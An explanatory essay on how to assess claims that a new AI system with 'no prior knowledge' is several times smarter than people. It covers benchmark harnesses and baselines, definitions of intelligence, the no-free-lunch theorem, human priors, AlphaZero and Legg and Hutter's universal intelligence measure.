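# Measuring the general intelligence of a new AI system that has no prior knowledge

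## What is being claimed when a new AI system is called several times smarter than people?

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since 1905, when Alfred Binet devised thirty short tasks for French children, and computer scientists have tried to measure it in machines since at least the 1960s. New machines are especially hard to assess because few test results exist and most come from the makers, who sometimes also say that the system started out knowing nothing about the world. If such a system beats people on an early test, someone will be tempted to call it several times smarter than humans.

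The twenty-puzzle example is invented. A laboratory trains a new system and says it has no prior knowledge, meaning that nothing built into its design or learned beforehand helps it on a test. The laboratory gives the system twenty puzzles, and it solves 18. Five of the laboratory's staff try the same puzzles and solve 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 6. Eighteen divided by six is three, so the laboratory announces a system "three times smarter than humans".

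The announcement contains four claims:

1. The system scored higher than these people on these twenty puzzles.
2. It is better than people at this kind of puzzle.
3. It has more general intelligence than people.
4. It has three times as much.

A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject all those below it on the list. Real announcements also move from scores to broader abilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. Kamradt praises both the model's ability to solve novel environments and how efficiently it learns to do so. He may well be right, but his claim about learning needs evidence other than the percentage of problems solved.

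### The score

To show that the system outscored the staff, the laboratory needs the answer sheets and some assurance that everyone took the same test under the same conditions, which must be specified in more detail than one might expect.

One of them is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. In the twenty-puzzle example, it is the average score of five employees, which is 6. ARC Prize used a different baseline in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the number of actions the median tested human took in a set of unfamiliar games. Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels. Both the five employees and the median tested human would be called "humans" in a headline.

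Another is the checkpoint, a saved version of a model from one point in its training. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. Its small network, CompressARC, learns one coloured-grid puzzle at a time. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour a set of boxes according to their position. After 50 learning steps, the network reproduced the lines between the boxes and little else. By step 350 it had the right colours in the outer boxes, but its output for the middle one was still uncertain, and by step 1,500 it had stopped improving. Both the step 50 and step 1,500 checkpoints are CompressARC, but the first fails this puzzle and the second usually passes it.

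A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it during a test, including its prompts, memory, tools and allowed attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting the model retain its reasoning and condense long histories. When ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

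The press then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that these scores came from different harnesses, and that Astra scored 62.7% on the one used for Sol. It admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra's score is about eight times Sol's on the shared harness, compared with about thirteen times when the harnesses are mixed.

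### The kind of puzzle

Even if the comparison were fair, the twenty puzzles would only be a sample, and the claim to be better at puzzles of this kind extends to those nobody tried. Supporting that claim requires fresh puzzles that neither the system nor its makers have seen, enough of them to make luck an unlikely explanation, and human participants who are not employees of a single laboratory.

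*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives an example of good evidence about a machine's ability at one kind of task. It introduces a very small network, the Tiny Recursive Model, which was trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and tested on 423,000 others. The best version solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, and the test set is too large for luck in the choice of puzzles to be a concern.

"This kind" also needs a definite meaning. ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, are both sets of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples, and their designers meant both to be easy for people. The same network design scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A laboratory that had tested it only on ARC-AGI-1 could have reported respectable skill at grid puzzles, and the ARC-AGI-2 result would have undermined that claim.

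### General intelligence

A laboratory can count solved puzzles, but it has to infer general intelligence, and the inference that works for people can fail for machines.

Skill is how well a system performs a given task now, however it came to do so. Psychologists use "ability" to mean a broader capacity that supports many skills, including skills at tasks the person has never met. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains the difference with chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general capacity to learn it, and could have used the same capacity to learn other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any such capacity, and what its builders had made was useful only for similar board games. Chollet objects that developers can "buy" skill, either by writing knowledge into the program or by supplying more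 training data. We may therefore learn a fair amount about the five employees from the same twenty puzzles, and much less about the system.

Success on one task may not even show that a design can learn another task. The version of Jolicoeur-Martineau's network that did best on Sudoku solved none of the test mazes after training on mazes. A different version solved 85.3% of them, though it scored only 74.7% on Sudoku.

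Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has built up over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of an adolescent, who may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallised intelligence, having lived for less time. Someone who claims that a system with no prior knowledge is highly intelligent presumably means something like fluid intelligence, but a system could solve eighteen puzzles using either kind.

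The claim also needs a definition of general intelligence, and there are several in use:

- The g factor is the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation among people's scores on different mental tests, and some psychologists treat it as the very definition of intelligence.
- For Legg and Hutter, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", an idea they turn into a formula called universal intelligence.
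- Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience.
- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go by the breadth of human cognitive abilities, and ask an artificial general intelligence to match or exceed a well-educated adult across ten domains, among them reasoning, memory, vision and speed.

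The evidence the laboratory still needs depends on which of these it means. The g factor is calculated from correlations between different tests, and the laboratory has given only one test. Legg and Hutter's definition would require results from many other environments. Chollet's would require knowing how much practice and built-in knowledge went into the 18. Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, most of the abilities have yet to be tested. If the puzzles are exercises in finding a hidden rule, a perfect score counts towards one ability within a single domain, and each domain carries a tenth of the total.

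Once the laboratory has chosen a definition, it has to show that its puzzles measure what it defined. Psychologists call this property of a test construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks measure abstract qualities only indirectly, unlike a ruler, which measures length directly. Legg and Hutter mention the memory and arithmetic tasks in some human intelligence tests. These tasks may be informative about a child, but they are trivial for a machine, and a perfect score on them is no reason to think a computer intelligent.

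*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence that would help. The laboratory could check whether the twenty puzzles cover the whole ability or only the part that fits neatly into a puzzle. It could check whether the scores track some outside sign of the ability. It could also check whether they correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which draws on 56 benchmarks and 53 models, concludes that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this way. That makes it hard to check a new test against an established one, since the established one may be no better validated.

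### Three times as much

A system could have more general intelligence than people even if "how many times more?" has no sensible answer. Answering with a number requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units. A count of puzzles solved is on a ratio scale, so 18 puzzles is three times as many as 6. To claim three times the intelligence, the laboratory would have to show that someone who solves none of the twenty puzzles has no intelligence, and that solving the nineteenth puzzle represents as much additional intelligence as solving the second. Averaging the staff's scores does not establish either of these.

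OpenAI's two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the underlying model, so it would be odd to say that the model had become three times as intelligent.

### What "no prior knowledge" can mean

The laboratory also says that its system has no prior knowledge, which makes the score look more impressive, just as a student who passes an exam without having taken the course seems cleverer than one who studied. But "no prior knowledge" can mean very different things: that the system knows no facts about the world, that it has had no earlier training on similar tasks, or that its design contains no built-in assumptions.

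A trained system can lack facts about the world. The Tiny Recursive Model learned from puzzles and had no pretraining on text, so it had no chance to learn about Paris or gravity. It still scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, beating several large language models of its day, including DeepSeek R1, which scored 15.8%.

However, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on puzzles of the same type, added 160 from a closely related collection, and made about a thousand variants of each by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) therefore examines whether the network's performance reflects general reasoning or a mixture of dataset-specific assumptions and extra computation during the test.

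Some practice of this sort is hard to avoid, because a system has to be trained on something, and one that ends up good at puzzles has most likely learned from similar tasks. A system that knows no language also cannot read a puzzle's instructions, so its makers must either design it to produce the right form of answer or train it until it does. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with animals, which experimenters have to guide with rewards, so that learning what the task is becomes hard to separate from solving it.

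CompressARC comes about as close as anything to a system with no earlier training on similar tasks. It starts afresh on each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, with the solution removed. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, a striking result for a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. Although the network never trained on the benchmark's training puzzles, Liao and Gu used them to help design it. Chollet's term "developer-aware generalization" takes this kind of knowledge into account. It means handling situations that are new to both the system and its developer.

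Liao and Gu designed CompressARC with inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. CompressARC treats a puzzle and its rotated, reflected or recoloured version alike. It has an operation for shifting things by one pixel, and it favours the solution that gives the shortest description of the whole puzzle. Liao and Gu also tried a more conventional image network under the same restriction on data, and it solved 0.75% of the puzzles. Both systems had so little to learn from that most of the difference between their scores has to come from the design.

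The oddest entry in the comparison is a brute-force search through possible rules, which reached 40% on a different portion of the benchmark. It is accurately listed as trained on "nothing", but it still has prior knowledge, because a programmer has to supply the rules it searches through.

A trained system can do without facts about Paris, but it can hardly do without assumptions. Chollet explains that a learner has to assume something about how data are structured in order to learn from them. If the laboratory in the twenty-puzzle example is telling the truth, it most probably means that its system knows no facts about the world. That leaves open how many similar puzzles the system practised on and what its designers built into it, either of which could account for a good part of the 18.

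## Can anything be intelligent with no prior knowledge at all?

Nothing can be intelligent with literally no prior knowledge, because a learner that assumes nothing cannot do better than guessing on cases it has not seen. The no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, makes this precise, and four cards are enough to illustrate it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learner has to label each of four cards "yes" or "no". The cards show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The learner sees the correct answers for the first three and has to guess the fourth. With two possible answers per card, there are 16 ways to label the set.

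Suppose both red cards are "yes" and the blue circle is "no". Two of the 16 labellings fit these answers, one with the blue square as "no" and one with it as "yes". Most people would guess "no" because they would conclude that "yes" means red, but nothing in the answers themselves favours either labelling. Each of the eight possible sets of three answers fits exactly two labellings in this way. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right for one and wrong for the other, so it is right for eight of the 16 labellings, the same as guessing by coin flip on average.

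A cleverer method of guessing does not help. The first learner in the table below looks for a simple rule, one that uses only colour or only shape, or gives every card the same answer. Six of the 16 labellings follow such a rule. The second learner guesses the opposite of the first.

| Learner | Right in the 6 simple labellings | Right in the other 10 | Right in all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a simple rule | 6 | 2 | 8 |
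| Does the opposite | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Always guesses "yes" | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The theorem extends this to any number of cards and answers. If there are *k* possible answers and every labelling counts equally, every learner has an average error rate of (*k* − 1)/*k* on unseen cases, or 90% with ten possible answers. The error rate includes only unseen cases because any learner with a memory can repeat the answers it was shown.

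In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) revisits the theorems he first published in 1996 and compares two scientists who choose among learning methods by testing them on data held back from training. The first scientist keeps the method that performs best, and the second keeps the one that performs worst. Across all possible problems, the second scientist's wins match the first's when each win is weighted by its size. People would still prefer the first scientist's approach, but that preference depends on an assumption about the world.

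### The reply: the world has structure

The totals in the table are equal only because every labelling has the same weight, and this assumption is the theorem's weak point. If the world used one of the six simple labellings nine times in ten, the first learner would be right 92% of the time and its opposite 8%.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object to giving every possibility equal weight because, if all sequences of sky colours are equally likely, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, go further and argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If so, the conclusion that nobody can learn mostly restates the assumption.

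Lattimore and Hutter propose weighting problems by simplicity instead. They measure the complexity of a string of answers by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million ones have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. Each extra bit in a program halves that program's contribution to the string's weight. They prove that some learner does better than chance under this weighting.

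They call the result extremely weak and the guaranteed advantage "possibly small". They prove more about a learner that always picks the simplest rule fitting its data, but no computer can carry out that procedure exactly. Even this learner needs good examples. In one case, it must learn to label each of the sixteen four-digit binary strings with its first digit. If it is shown only the first eight strings, whose labels are all 0, it adopts the rule "always 0" and gets the other eight wrong. With examples chosen at random, it would very likely find the right rule.

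*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) offers empirical evidence that the real world favours simple rules. Real datasets compress well, which almost no randomly chosen dataset would. Goldblum and colleagues also turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel per entry, and fed the images to a network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the network's design should have been a handicap, but the network still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to its preference for simple solutions.

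Their experiment with untrained language models bears most directly on the claim of "no prior knowledge". They set the internal numbers of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, at random and had it produce sequences of ten symbols, using only two different symbols. Simple repeating sequences came out far more often than complicated ones, so the model was biased towards some patterns before it had seen any data.

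### What the reply concedes

A preference for simple rules is an inductive bias. Lattimore and Hutter accept this, but call the bias universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. Wolpert answers that they have merely assumed one weighting of problems and shown that some learners do better under it, which is consistent with his theorem. He adds that unequal weights help a learner only if they favour the same problems the learner does. In a world that favoured the ten complicated labellings of the cards, the learner who did the opposite would do better.

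"Simple" also needs a definition. A description that is short in one language may be long in another, so the bias depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer that runs the descriptions. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that any learner a computer can run counts as preferring simplicity in some language. He thinks researchers would do better to examine the particular biases of their learners than to appeal to simplicity in general.

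I therefore think the theorem rules out a learner that does well on unseen cases while assuming nothing, but not one with a few broad assumptions that serve it across a great many subjects. The second kind is presumably what most people want from general intelligence. In the invented twenty-puzzle example, a system that solves 18 new puzzles without luck or leaked answers must be biased towards the kind of rules that puzzle-makers invent.

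### There is no cleverest learner

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable learner fails on some pattern. His proof does not average over worlds, so it avoids the argument about weights.

The task is to predict the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. For any given learner, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts from the digits before it. The learner gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence has a definite pattern, because a program can produce it by running the learner and reversing each prediction.

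A better learner is now easy to build. It starts by copying the old learner's predictions, switches to predicting the troublesome sequence after a mistake, and switches back after another. The switching eventually stops, and the predictions stay correct, on every sequence the old learner could master and also on the troublesome one. But the new learner is also computable, so the same method produces a sequence that it can't master. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

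*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) extends the result to several other kinds of prediction. It shows that any learner of this kind masters only a countable infinity of sequences, as many as there are whole numbers, and fails on a larger, uncountable infinity of others. Every learner also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds only where the original learner fails.

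Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of universal prediction, proposed combining all the computable ways of predicting and giving more weight to those that have done well so far. This combination eventually succeeds on every computable sequence, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach on the grounds that computable patterns include essentially any natural environment one could conceive of. But as Sterkenburg explains, it follows from Putnam's argument that no computer can run the combination, and any approximation that a computer can run loses the guarantee of eventual success.

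I don't think this result should worry a laboratory much. The sequence that defeats a learner is built from that learner's mistakes, and little in nature behaves like that, although a human opponent might. The result matters more for the idea that all learners can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Putnam's construction shows that some learners do strictly better than others, but a learner and its evil twin succeed on entirely different sequences, so deciding which is more intelligent requires a view about which sequences matter.

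### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

People also have a lot of prior knowledge, which is easy to overlook because nearly everyone shares it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps by changing a game so that players could not rely on it.

Researchers built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions with the same layout, goal and shortest route, but with a different appearance or different controls. They recruited 120 people online for each version. Each person played only once, without being told the goal.

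| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes |
| Disguised empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
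| Plain blocks in place of objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of the visual cues about objects masked together | 20 minutes |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. The players' routes help explain the delays. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did so, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block would open another.

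In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Those who quit probably found the game harder than those who stayed, so the 20-minute average may well understate the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply harder to look at by giving similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error. They used a smaller game because the program couldn't handle the full one. Masking the objects, their meanings or the places one can walk made no significant difference, but the program took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers trace this to the program's image network, which is designed to treat similar-looking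 patches in similar ways. So even a program that was supposed to have no knowledge of the world had a built-in and useful assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

The program also needed far more actions than people to finish a simple game with a robot and a princess, about four million compared with about 3,000. With the pictures scrambled, people needed about 6,500 and the program still needed about four million. The first comparison overstates people's raw learning ability because they benefited from what they already knew about ladders and princesses.

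Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A test designer could therefore make a machine outscore people by putting rewards where people don't expect them, without making the machine more intelligent.

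### What infants start with

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that humans are not blank learners, even at the start of life. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), Spelke and Kinzler propose that humans begin with separate systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. Chollet later drew on this work when he designed the ARC puzzles.

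Infants can't answer questions, so much of the evidence comes from how long they look at things. In a 1983 experiment, Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two separate pieces. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, as though they had expected one connected object.

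Four-month-old infants have had time to learn, and later experiments found that newborns do not respond in this way, so the expectation might come from early experience or from a visual system that is still maturing. Studies of newly hatched chicks partly avoid this problem because researchers can control everything a chick has seen. Chicks that had become attached to a partly hidden triangle later preferred a complete triangle to one with a piece missing, although they had never seen the complete shape. This is good evidence that some animals start with assumptions about objects, but it doesn't settle how much human infants start with.

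Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at about 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues noticed that this order resembles their own results, in which losing the cues that develop earliest slowed adult players most. With so few cues to put in order, the match could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that people rely most on the knowledge they have had longest.

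### Tests that were meant to be free of culture

Psychologists faced a practical version of the same problem when they wanted to compare people with different languages and schooling. Raymond Cattell published a "culture-free" intelligence test in 1940. Such tests are now more often called "culture-fair", which is a weaker claim. The best-known test in this tradition is Raven's Progressive Matrices, first published in the 1930s. Each item is a pattern of abstract shapes with one piece missing, and the person picks the piece that completes it, without having to understand words or recall facts.

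Scores on tests designed to be culture-free have risen sharply from one generation to the next, which suggests that they do depend on culture. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), James Flynn showed that scores on a version of Raven's test, which the Dutch army gave to nearly all young men called up for service, rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. Genes cannot have changed that much in thirty years. Flynn also found that gains on tests of this kind were generally larger than gains on tests of school knowledge such as vocabulary, although the designers of culture-free tests would have expected the opposite.

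Flynn doubted that the Dutch had become that much more intelligent. He argued that such a gain should have produced an obvious cultural renaissance, and nobody had reported one. Researchers still disagree about the causes. Better nutrition could have raised real ability, while longer schooling and more practice with abstract pictures could have raised scores by making the task more familiar. Either way, scores still depended on the environment people grew up in, even though the test left out words and facts. If the laboratory in the invented twenty-puzzle example had used puzzles like Raven's and recruited its five employees in 1952, their average might well have been lower than 6, and the system would have looked even more superhuman with the same score.

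### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The most famous machines described as learning from nothing play board games. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It introduced AlphaGo Zero, which never studied a game played by humans. The program began with random moves and improved by playing itself, 4.9 million times in the first three days.

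The title "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" is accurate if "human knowledge" means human games and strategic advice. But Silver and colleagues report that they gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, including the scoring. They also gave it a network suited to grids, which received the board as a 19-by-19 grid. The training relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

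The designers also wrote the search procedure, which uses the rules to explore possible continuations before each move. The search made the system much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, Silver and colleagues rated the full system at 5,185 and its network without the search at 3,055, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

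The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was better than people at Go is excellent, although it comes from games against other programs. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 games to 0 against top professionals online. Both opponents had proved themselves against the best human players available, which the five employees in the twenty-puzzle example have not done.

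AlphaZero, which DeepMind described fully in 2018, used a single method to play Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It no longer relied on the symmetry of the Go board, which the other two games lack. In a thousand chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

That shows the training method is fairly general, but each trained system was still a specialist. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. AlphaZero also needed 44 million practice games to learn chess. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000, so AlphaZero had roughly 200 lifetimes of practice. By Chollet's definition, which takes experience into account, such results are much better evidence of skill than of intelligence. Board games also suit this approach unusually well. A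 program that has the exact rules can generate as much practice as its owners will pay for, but few problems outside games come with a complete set of rules.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that these systems did not start from a blank slate. He said the search procedure and the network's grid-based design amounted to innate knowledge, since people had built them in. He wanted researchers to study openly what a learner should start with, and suggested candidates such as objects, causality and things that persist over time. His list overlaps considerably with Spelke's.

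Defenders of the DeepMind approach have several good answers. Silver and colleagues had publicly listed what they supplied. The search procedure contains no Go strategy, and AlphaZero used the same one for three games. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in machines, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods such as search and learning tend to overtake hand-built knowledge as computers get faster. DeepMind then removed more of the supplied knowledge. MuZero, published in full in 2020, searched with a learned model of the game instead of the programmed rules, and it matched AlphaZero's play in all three games. It still received the list of legal moves in the current position, and its designers still supplied the search procedure.

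As Marcus argues, none of these systems was a blank slate, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives a general reason why a blank slate could not succeed. But his critics are right that a system can reach superhuman skill with far less built-in knowledge of the game than most people had expected. The two sides still disagree about how much knowledge to build in.

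## Can a test be built that needs no prior knowledge?

A test can avoid relying on facts about the world, but its writers must still choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts. These choices favour some learners over others, which is probably unavoidable given the no-free-lunch theorem. Several researchers have tried to base the choices on mathematics instead of human judgement. They produced a test that both people and machines can take. The first people to take it did no better than a simple learning program from 1989.

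### The formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the most ambitious of these attempts. It applies to any agent, meaning anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. The environment gives it an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent has to work out its aim from the rewards alone, so it needs no language.

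Legg and Hutter imagine putting the agent in every environment that a computer can simulate. They define its score as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), or "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
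- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

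An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", and the player keeps each note by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Adding up results from many environments should keep one such trap from deciding the score.

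The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A basic program that remembers which actions have brought reward would score higher, since it could get some reward in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses.

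### Estimating the score

No computer can calculate universal intelligence exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method can compute an environment's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including some that keep running, and no general method can tell whether those will ever finish.

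Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by writing programs at random. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random output. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it, so the sampling gives a shorter program more weight without anyone having to calculate its complexity.

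Each program served as an environment. Legg and Veness discarded those that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn and averaged the rewards an agent earned in the rest. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They compared six programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the scores were in the expected order. The random program scored lowest, followed by one that ignored its observations, and then three increasingly sophisticated learning algorithms. MC-AIXI scored highest. It approximates AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because it learned slowly. The ranking therefore depended on how much practice the testers allowed, even with the same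 environments and formula.

The expected order is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the test measures intelligence, because Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it agreed with what they already believed. They also chose the best settings for each learning algorithm, so the algorithms had some help from their designers. No people took the test, and they might have struggled with it, because Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols.

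### The choice of reference machine

The larger difficulty is that complexity depends on the reference machine. Imagine a test with two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. The environments have complexities of 3 and 5 bits on one machine, but 5 and 3 bits on another.

| Complexity of the two environments | Score of agent A | Score of agent B | Comparison |
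|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.063 | A scores 1.9 times as much as B |
| 5 bits and 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.109 | B scores about 2.1 times as much as A |

Each agent behaves identically in both rows, so the figure "1.9 times" is incomplete without the name of the machine.

Any reference machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes complexity by at most the length of that program. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a description that is a million bits long. They matter much more here, because a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, and the simplest environments carry most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments would have roughly 95% of the total weight.

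According to Legg and Veness, a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. One resembling Prolog, a language for logic, would give more weight to environments with logical rules. A more elaborate machine could imitate the real world and weight each problem by how often it occurs there. That might well make the most useful test, but it would also put a lot of knowledge about the world back into the test.

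### How far the choice can move a score

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of machine can change a score by almost any amount. For example, AIXI has the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, but on another machine it can score arbitrarily close to zero while other agents score almost 1.

The proof uses a trap much like the one with the banknotes. Once AIXI's first action is known, one can write an environment in which that action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The same construction would work against any agent whose first action is predictable.

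A similar method can raise a score. Leike and Hutter show that for any program a computer can run, one can choose a reference machine on which the program scores as close as one likes to the maximum available on that machine. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the favoured program would do, and gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The favoured program could even be one that does nothing. So if the laboratory in the invented twenty-puzzle example could choose the reference machine after training its system, it could put the system near the top of a test that satisfied the formula perfectly.

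Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. The obvious remedy is to require a natural machine, but "natural" is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but found that the calculation does not converge. Another rule would accept only machines with a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, and they expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

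Other remedies change the test. Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below a certain complexity, which would make the results depend less on the machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to put the cut-off, that agents of low ability need the simple environments, and that complex ones take longer to give reliable results. One could also let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness say that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then do well whichever machine was used. But this practice gives the agent prior knowledge of the test.

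Another option is to drop the weights and check only whether an agent's average performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment. This standard does not depend on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet it by walking into a trap. Hardly any reward is available after that, so it is easy to do as well as possible.

These results do not show that sensible machines would give very different results in practice. When Legg and Veness made small changes to their machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of the outputs, their results stayed much the same. But they did not try a substantially different machine, which would have been a better check.

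### A test that adapts to the agent

In the 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo built a test from series of letters such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m, and calculated the difficulty of each series from the complexity of its pattern. People's scores on this test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. However, fairly simple programs turned out to do well on IQ questions of this sort, and solving the series requires knowing the order of the alphabet, which is prior knowledge.

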